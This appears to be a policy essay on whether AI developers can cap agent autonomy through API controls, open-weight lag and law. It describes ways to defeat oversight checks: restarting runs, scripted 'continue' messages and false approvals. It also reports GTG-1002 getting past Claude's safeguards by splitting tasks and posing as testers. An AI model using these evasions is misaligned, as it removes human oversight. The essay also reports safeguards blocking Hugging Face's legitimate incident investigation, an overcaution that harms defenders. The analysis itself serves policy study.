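- The tool definitions. Each gives a tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs. Here there are two, `find_order` and `send_reply`.
- The history so far, which contains the customer's email, Claude's request to look up the order, and the result that the program reported.

Classifiers check the text for signs of prohibited use, and Anthropic may block the output. If nothing looks wrong, Claude replies with a request to use `send_reply`, and the contractor's program carries out the request.

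The records a provider keeps depend on the model and the contract. For most of its own models, Google Cloud logs a prompt only if a classifier flags it as suspicious. It stores the prompt for up to 90 days, and an employee may read it and ask the customer to explain. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, presumably the larger ones, are exempt from this logging by default.

Google is stricter with the strongest models it resells from Anthropic and OpenAI. It keeps logs of every prompt and reply for up to 30 days, though some developers grant exemptions to approved projects. Anthropic also requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google's cloud to share this data with Anthropic, so it can see how they use the models even though they buy them through Google.

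### What the requests leave out

Approval happens on the customer's side, so the next API request contains the same result, "reply sent", whether or not the owner read the draft. A long gap between requests might mean that someone read the draft, but a slow mail server could also cause it.

Anthropic can't be sure what a tool does either. A tool named `send_reply` might email a customer, save a draft, or belong to a test that sends nothing. The contractor wrote the tool's description and their program returns its result, so Anthropic has to rely on the contractor for both.

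Providers also have trouble telling which requests belong to the same run. Anthropic studied API calls one at a time partly because its researchers chose not to try to infer how each customer's agent was built. The history in each request would help link requests from the same run, because the twentieth request normally repeats the first nineteen steps. A provider could match these repeated openings, much as its servers already do when they reuse earlier work to save money.

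Google Cloud describes a related technique for a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. It converts prompts into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments of text, and analyses them for patterns of use. This kind of matching fails when the scaffolding condenses the conversation history, starts a helper agent, or opens a new conversation for each email.

### The levers and how precise they are

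Training Claude to stop and ask affects every customer at once, but Claude can't tell who answers. If the contractor's program replies "yes, go ahead" to every question, Claude continues as if the owner had agreed.

Refusing a particular tool call is much more precise, since it leaves the rest of the account alone. It works when the danger is visible in the request. But an ordinary email reply looks the same whether or not the owner will read it first, so a classifier can't tell the two cases apart. Refusals also block legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that a block doesn't by itself mean the customer broke a rule, and it lets security and life-sciences researchers apply for adjusted safeguards.

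Rate limits restrict how much an account can do in a given time. A programmer closely supervising ten coding agents might reach a limit that an unsupervised agent answering one email an hour never would.

Identity checks show a developer who is responsible for an account, but not how the customer's agent works. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail the check.

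Suspending an account stops everything that runs on it. Safety identifiers allow a narrower response. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* explains that they let OpenAI trace abuse to one end user and make it less likely to interrupt service for the whole organisation.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended both models for everyone the same day, claiming that there was no other way to comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). Anthropic could stop its models, but it evidently didn't have enough information about its users to block only foreign nationals.

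### A rule against unattended runs over one hour

Suppose Anthropic changed its policy to ban unattended runs of more than an hour. After Christmas the bookshop has 300 unanswered emails, and at 10 pm the agent starts on them in a single run. Each email takes five calls to Claude, and each call takes 20 seconds. The agent makes its 181st call at 11 pm, when the hour is up.

| What Anthropic would have to establish | What it could check | What would defeat the check |
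|---|---|---|
| The calls belong to one run | The 181st request repeats the opening of the first | A program that starts a new run for each email |
| The run has lasted an hour | The times at which its own server received the requests | A program that stops after 59 minutes and restarts from a summary |
| Nobody was attending | Messages in the history that seem to come from a person | Software that writes "continue", or an owner who watches without typing |

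Anthropic can measure the time itself if it keeps a record that links the requests. The contractor could escape the limit without meaning to, because the original program already starts a new run for each email. The same work would then be 300 runs of 100 seconds each, and the agent would work unattended until 6.20 in the morning without breaking the rule.

A recent change would make some evasion harder. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. It did this to prevent other companies from copying its models, but the change would also stop a customer from later inserting an approval that was never given. The customer's software could still send a false approval during the conversation.

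It is hardest to establish whether a person is involved. Anthropic might train a classifier to guess this from the text. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 accounts break the rule, and that the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 180 accounts that broke the rule and 490 that didn't. Even with a fairly good classifier, Anthropic would be wrong about nearly three-quarters of the customers it accused.

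Alternatively, the developer could send the account holder a code every hour and refuse further requests until somebody entered it. This would show that a person had responded, but not that they had looked at any emails. The check might suit a shop with one agent, but a company with thousands would probably automate the answer or switch to a provider that didn't require a code.

Anthropic could apply the rule far more easily in Claude Code, because it writes the program that displays the approval prompts. Few users would notice, since turns rarely last that long. But if Anthropic could enforce the rule only on its own agents, anyone who wanted longer runs would have a reason to use someone else's scaffolding.

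### How Anthropic caught GTG-1002

Developers have had more success detecting forbidden purposes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built a framework around Claude Code and used it to try to break into the computer networks of roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these intrusions succeeded.

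The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. This got past Claude's training and, for a while, Anthropic's monitoring.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack, in mid-September 2025, because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group was making thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no person could do by hand. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. It hasn't published a start date or a total number of requests, so outsiders can't calculate how long the group worked before anyone noticed, but the group evidently had enough time to steal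 data.

Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. People also authorised the use of stolen credentials and chose which data to take. They had to check Claude's results carefully because these sometimes included passwords that didn't work.

The campaign therefore had approval steps at the points where a rule on autonomy would probably require them. Such a rule would have done little good, because the attackers themselves gave the approval. Anthropic could ban them because breaking into other people's networks violates its policy no matter who approves it.

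Anthropic could also see the group's activity unusually well because the group was using Claude Code. A group that wrote its own agent loop and used Claude through the API might have been harder to track.

### Stolen keys and disposable accounts

Less well-resourced attackers have since adopted similar methods. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls the report the company's most detailed account of such misuse. In most of the cyber operations the report covers, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it stole.

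A single politically motivated attacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The attacker's software switched between keys, so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks. Checking account holders' identities doesn't help much against stolen keys, since the accounts belong to genuine customers.

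Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how quickly it catches typical misuse. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable had been on sale only since June and few organisations had access to Mythos.

Anthropic bans far more accounts than these cases suggest. It banned 11.4 million in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the preceding six months (Anthropic, 2026). Users appealed 398,000 times, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed.

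Most of the banned accounts were probably disposable. The total includes accounts banned for breaching Anthropic's terms of service or its rules on supported countries, as well as its usage policy. By contrast, Anthropic based a study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it banned in the year to March 2026. Two-thirds of those had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

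Banning an account often achieves little when its owner can easily open another. Anthropic says it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, and that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic does not publish how many accounts it has banned for leaving an agent unsupervised, and it may have banned none, since no general rule forbids the practice.

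### Several providers, one agent

A customer can also divide an agent's work between models from different companies, so that each company sees only part of the job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that offenders increasingly seemed to use several models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) added that they may use different models at different stages. Honest businesses do the same when they plan with one model and write with a cheaper one.

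Providers can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp and later passed signals to other companies. Anthropic has also given other AI developers its findings about a network of fake dating apps. Companies can cooperate on fraud because they agree it is wrong and the number of suspects is manageable. To enforce a one-hour limit across providers, they would have to exchange records about ordinary customers, including how much each customer buys from a competitor.

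Resellers also limit what a developer can see, because thousands of users may appear as one account. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale. OpenAI now requires companies to get its approval before offering others direct access to its models, but not before building the models into their own products.

Until 2022, OpenAI reviewed its customers' applications. In November of that year it stopped requiring customers even to register, and relied on monitoring instead. A review is one of the few ways to find out whether an agent has an approval step. OpenAI could bring reviews back for some agents, such as those that move money, but it has many more customers now, and a contractor could remove the approval step the day after the review.

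Closer monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. To see more of what the bookshop's agent does, Anthropic would have to store and examine letters from the shop's customers, who never agreed to Anthropic's terms. Google exempts customers with master agreements from most such scrutiny by default, which suggests that closer monitoring would be applied unevenly.

Better labels might reduce a developer's need to read what passes through its API. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a service that forwards customers' requests to several providers. It can send OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a code for each end user that doesn't reveal who the person is but lets the provider act against that user alone. However, the codes don't distinguish between agents, and one person may run a dozen.

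An agent identifier would extend the idea. The contractor would register the bookshop's agent once, and every request would carry the agent's number and the number of the current run. Anthropic could add up the agent's working hours without comparing texts, so it would notice 300 short runs in one night. It could also suspend that agent without affecting the owner's other uses of Claude.

Somebody with a stolen key could send a false number, or a new one every hour. A verified customer such as a bank would probably comply, because lying would put its account at risk. But even with an accurate label, Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone was reading the emails. It would have to run the approval step itself, as it does in Duet, or trust what the customer says.

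## How long open-weight models leave the API binding

Everything Anthropic could do about the bookshop's agent, such as running classifiers or requiring an agent identifier, depends on the agent sending its requests to Anthropic's servers. If the contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it in the shop instead, the agent no longer sends requests to Anthropic.

This matters little if the downloaded model is too weak for the job. How much control a developer keeps therefore depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates range from about three to seven months.

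### What a download ends

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of open and closed models. It explains that a developer permanently loses the controls an API gives it when it releases a model's weights. The developer has no account to suspend and receives no log of what an agent did. It can't withdraw the model either, because people can keep their copies and pass them on.

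At first, a downloaded model behaves as its developer trained it to, for example by refusing to help with an attack. But whoever holds the weights can train it further on examples in which it complies, and AISI says this often reverses refusal training easily. AISI's testers rarely met a refusal. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, so they tried again. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the model helped develop exploits without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

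Honest users also benefit from developers' lack of control over open-weight models. If the bookshop ran one itself, it could keep its customers' letters on its own machine, and no supplier could change or retire the model.

### What still restrains the user

The best open-weight models are too big for most people's computers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the leading Chinese developers all have models near or above one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size takes up about a terabyte, and a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold about 3% of it. People could run smaller models at home, but these would be further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's research summary *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

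Most small businesses would instead pay a hosting company to run the model. That company can suspend accounts and keep logs, so a government could make it enforce a limit. But while only Anthropic and its resellers can supply Claude, many companies can host the same open weights, so a customer turned away by one can get an identical model from another.

Running a large model privately also takes skilled staff, so it is more practical for a bank than for a bookshop. Price is less of an obstacle. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long cyberattack test using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

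Capable criminals can evidently get past these obstacles. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. Its next estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months, or 8 points on the index.

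To get this figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day, found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better, and averaged the time gaps. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This is a generous test, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

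For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and its lag grew by a day each day until a better open-weight model came out. The generous test allows for the two-point difference being noise.

Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may serve the models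 badly.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and comparisons with earlier closed models differ. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it with GPT-5.4, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
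| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

The same model was thus about three to seven months behind, depending on the test. These lags are the time between two release dates. Epoch's average also includes the wait for the next open-weight release, so its method would give somewhat longer lags.

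The long simulated attack is the closest of these tests to an agent's work. AISI asked each model to carry out a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best closed model even when it was new.

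AISI has only a few simulated networks, so it gives this result less weight than the results from its 70 short tasks. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. If they couldn't sustain a plan, open-weight models are further behind as agents than their scores on short tasks suggest.

Open-weight models have been catching up on AISI's cyber tests, where they lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. A later estimate by Epoch, from October 2026, shows no further narrowing. It put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. Kimi K3 had beaten GLM-5.2 in AISI and CAISI's test of developing exploits for flaws in Chrome, but it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

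A model that trails the frontier can still be good enough for a great deal of work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Epoch's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

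### From months to length of task

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in time horizon, the length of the longest task an agent completes at a given success rate. Suppose the best closed agent's horizon is *H* today and doubles every *D* months. An open-weight agent with a lag of *L* months now has the horizon that the best closed agent had *L* months ago, which is *H* × 2^(−*L*/*D*).

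| Lag (*L*) | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 69% |
| 4 months | 50% | 61% |
| 7 months | 30% | 43% |
| 12 months | 13% | 23% |

If the best closed agent could complete ten-hour tasks half the time, and its horizon doubled every four months, an agent four months behind would manage five-hour tasks at the same success rate. An agent seven months behind would manage three-hour tasks. The last row roughly describes someone limited to a home computer.

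The four-month doubling time is assumed. The 5.7-month doubling time, for models released since 2024, comes from a study of hacking tasks summarised in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The study also put the open-weight GLM-5 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Because that lag equals one doubling time, GLM-5's horizon would be half as long as that of the best closed models by the formula, or about 1.6 hours against 3.2. Ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates for the study's new tasks, according to the newsletter *Import AI 452*.

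The calculation assumes that horizons keep doubling at a steady rate and, above all, that a lag on a general index also applies to agents. AISI's results suggest that the lag may be longer for agents. The calculation also assumes that both agents have equally good scaffolding, but Claude and GPT tend to do better in their own developers' products.

Comparisons between open-weight and closed models also need similar token budgets. When the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed hacking tasks with up to 10 million tokens each, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Someone with a cheap open-weight model might therefore make up much of the lag by letting it run longer, as long as it keeps advancing through the task. GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's simulated attack, which suggests that open-weight models sometimes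 won't keep advancing.

### Scarcity and delay

Developers might restrict their models to keep the most capable agents scarce. They can do this for as long as open-weight models stay a constant time behind. If that lag is always four months, and the length of task agents can handle doubles every four months, the company with the best closed model can always withhold an agent that handles tasks twice as long as any agent a refused customer could build.

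Keeping a particular level of autonomy out of use is harder. Suppose closed models became able to do eight-hour tasks unsupervised in January, and every closed developer refused to allow it. With a four-month lag, open-weight agents could do the same work in May, whatever the doubling time. The developers would have delayed such agents by four months, and would then have to persuade somebody else to restrict them.

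The lag may also be longer after a sudden advance. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. A lag of four to seven months would have put open-weight models at that level between August and November, but AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether they would repeat these jumps. Kimi K3's results suggest they had not done so by the summer.

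A lag of a few months can be useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview's restricted release for the same purpose. Four months is enough for a software company to repair many known flaws, but rarely enough for a legislature to agree on how far an agent may act alone.

Open-weight models can already answer routine emails, so the bookshop owner wouldn't have to wait for an alternative to Anthropic's API. If Anthropic required her to approve each reply her email agent writes, she could switch and avoid the rule without losing much quality. She might stay anyway, since she knows the product and one click per email may bother her less than changing suppliers. For ordinary work like hers, API rules limit people mainly because the API is convenient, and only while following the rules bothers them less than switching.

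### Whether restraint changes the lag

Closed developers could shorten or lengthen the lag by holding back. If they all stopped improving their models for four months while open-weight developers continued at the same pace, a four-month lag would disappear. A six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November would shorten that lag by about a third if the other closed developers waited too.

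Open-weight developers might not keep up their pace, however, because some of them may be distilling closed models, which means training on those models' output. An agent's output can include its tool calls and how it recovered when one failed. Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of the original training without repeating all of it. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't use, so withholding Mythos Preview from the public also kept it from most would-be imitators.

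Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". They didn't prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training on the same base model. That training could include distillation, or it could equally be Z.ai's own reinforcement learning.

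Anthropic has complained about distillation and acted against it, most visibly by banning the fraudulent accounts it linked to Alibaba. In March 2026 it added code to Claude Code that could detect whether a user was in China or connected to a Chinese AI laboratory. Alibaba banned its employees from using the product after a programmer found the code, and Anthropic said it would remove the code, according to The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain about cheaper rivals, but the complaint could still be true.

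The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at developing exploits. This is plausible, because a model trained on Claude's output would learn little about exploits from requests that Claude refused. If so, Claude's refusals limit what models trained on its output can do, as well as what customers can do with Claude itself.

### The defenders who turned to GLM-5.2

Refusals also give people a reason to keep an open-weight model ready. In July, Hugging Face's security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events after OpenAI's test agents broke into the company. The team first sent the log to frontier models through commercial APIs. It was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's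 *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the frontier models as Claude Opus and Fable.

The team then ran agents based on GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The agents reconstructed the timeline and worked out which credentials the intruders had touched in hours, a job that Hugging Face says would usually take days. None of the attack data or the credentials in it left the company's systems.

This is strong evidence that control at the API also stops legitimate work. The safeguards blocked requests because of their content, so a limit on autonomy might not have caused this failure. But the investigators were using many agents to work through a long log under time pressure, and a cap on how long agents can run unattended could also have stopped them. Anthropic's adjusted safeguards for security researchers might have helped if Hugging Face had obtained access to them before the attack.

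Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other defenders to have their own capable model ready in advance. But David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty, according to posts reported by SiliconANGLE (2026).

Sacks is right that such a limit has less effect once a good substitute exists, and that it drives customers to that substitute. But his argument would justify removing almost any safeguard once one competitor lacked it, even if the safeguard still stopped attackers without the hardware or skill to run another model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar disagreement. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that a system that stops one attack can fend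 off millions more. A critic replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

### China may hold back its own models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag also depends on what China lets its companies publish. In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to open as well as closed models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

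On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that crosses any of three thresholds.

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, among them Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but none from DeepSeek or Z.ai.
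- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage. The draft names no ranking body, so this could cover many models.

*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, explains that the draft rules exempt technology already in the public domain, including technology released as open source. The government may also grant automatic licences for open-source technology. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

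The draft would also restrict exports of agent technology for planning, tool use and cooperation between agents when it exceeds certain performance levels. These rules would control which technology leaves China, not how far a foreign user may let an agent act alone.

Consultation closed on 15 November, and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could now release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company had immediately confirmed this, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If it is true,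 the government may intend to supervise open releases more than to stop them.

Some companies have become more cautious before the rules are final. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3.

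If the strongest Chinese models became closed, open-weight models would fall further behind closed ones unless developers elsewhere released comparable ones. The draft doesn't restrict API access, so foreigners could still use the Chinese models through their developers' servers. A business that Anthropic had refused could turn to Moonshot or Alibaba, though either company could also refuse it. But neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government can recall the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded, so anyone with enough hardware can keep running agents at that level.

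## Where the law puts the decision, and whether it can rest with developers

No model developer can restrain an agent that runs on downloaded weights, but a law can bind the business that uses it. The European Union's AI Act does this for sensitive uses such as hiring, and divides the duties among the companies that supply the model, build the agent and use it. American states have aimed their laws at the largest developers, and China has told state bodies not to install a particular agent. None of these rules sets a general limit on how long an agent may run or what it may do without approval.

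### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in 2024 and doesn't define agents. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a summary of official guidance by the law firm ECIJA, says the Act normally covers agents anyway, because a general-purpose model combined with an interface counts as an "AI system".

Companies that supply general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, report incidents and secure it against attack. These duties mostly concern the model, not whether a customer's agent waits for approval.

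The provider of a system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. Their heaviest duties apply only if the system is high-risk, which depends mainly on its purpose. An annex to the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The bookshop's email agent presumably falls outside all of them, so the Act leaves the approval step to the owner.

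A company can become a provider without developing anything. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, this happens when the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A separate test applies to anyone who retrains a general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at a third of the original training compute, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* adds that the modifier's duties cover only the modification. This test does not cover people who write scaffolding, who can make an agent far more autonomous without retraining the model.

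The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's "risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer assigns overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

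Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reverse its output and stop it. Article 14 also requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain kinds of biometric identification. An agent with another high-risk purpose can apparently act without that confirmation and still comply, provided somebody competent is watching and can intervene.

### One hiring agent, three companies

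Suppose a small software firm uses Claude's API to build an agent that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and emails those it rejects. A chain of bookshops in Ireland buys it. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) analyses a similar recruiting tool and concludes that the firm that builds it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has put a general-purpose product to a high-risk use.

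| Company | Role | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Provider of the model | Document the model; evaluate and secure it if it poses systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| The software firm | Provider of the hiring agent | Manage and document risks, design human oversight, declare conformity, register the agent | 2 December 2027 |
| The bookshop chain | Deployer | Assign overseers, monitor the agent, keep logs for at least six months, inform applicants | 2 December 2027 |

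The duties for high-risk uses like this one were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by sixteen months, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If the chain's own staff made the agent with an agent builder, the chain would be both provider and deployer. Data Protection Report (2026) warns that companies can take on a provider's duties this way by accident.

The firm would still have these duties if it added an approval step. Data Protection Report explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and so cannot make it low-risk. The Act exempts some narrow tasks, such as extracting data from CVs or scheduling interviews. But systems that profile people don't qualify, which, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, excludes a substantial proportion of the tools employers use.

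When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, Article 25 requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Another paragraph of the article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model, and makes no exception for suppliers that disclaim high-risk uses.

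Under the draft guidelines, a broadly marketed system is presumed to be meant for high-risk uses unless its provider consistently excludes them, and a disclaimer in the terms of service may not be enough, according to DLA Piper (2026). A developer whose website recommends its assistant for recruitment could therefore be treated as the provider of a high-risk system.

For now, the strictest limit on this agent's autonomy is Anthropic's rule on human review of hiring recommendations. An agent that emails rejections by itself would break that rule. After December 2027, the same agent might still satisfy Article 14 if an overseer could step in and reverse its decisions, though EU data-protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions about people.

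### High-risk work that nobody assigned

The Act assumes that somebody decides to use a system for a high-risk purpose. But a general assistant with tools can end up serving one without anyone making that decision. For example, if a manager tells an AI assistant to clear a mailbox that contains forty job applications, it might rank them and reject the weakest, even though the developer didn't sell it as a hiring tool and the manager didn't ask it to screen applicants.

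Schnurr thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to such a case and asks for further guidance on who is responsible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of what an agent can do, which systems and data it reaches, and whom it affects. That inventory would include the mailbox if the provider knew about it. A developer selling a general assistant usually doesn't know what is in its customers' mailboxes, so the manager's employer is better placed to draw up the inventory, or at least to keep job applications away from the assistant.

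The Act also places few demands on hobbyists. It imposes no deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and it exempts free and open-source systems unless someone supplies them for a high-risk use or one of a few other regulated uses (amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, 2026). A hobbyist running OpenClaw at home could be exempt on both grounds, but an employer using it to screen job applicants would not be.

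### American rules for developers, Chinese limits on users

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, but only if the harm reaches more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A wrong refund from the bookshop's agent falls far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets large developers.

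The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026 is less demanding. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Like the state laws, it makes developers accountable for their own conduct and leaves customers free to remove an approval step.

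China has placed restrictions on the users of agents. In March 2026 government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to tell their superiors about copies they had already installed. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) reports that the ban also covered some employees' personal phones.

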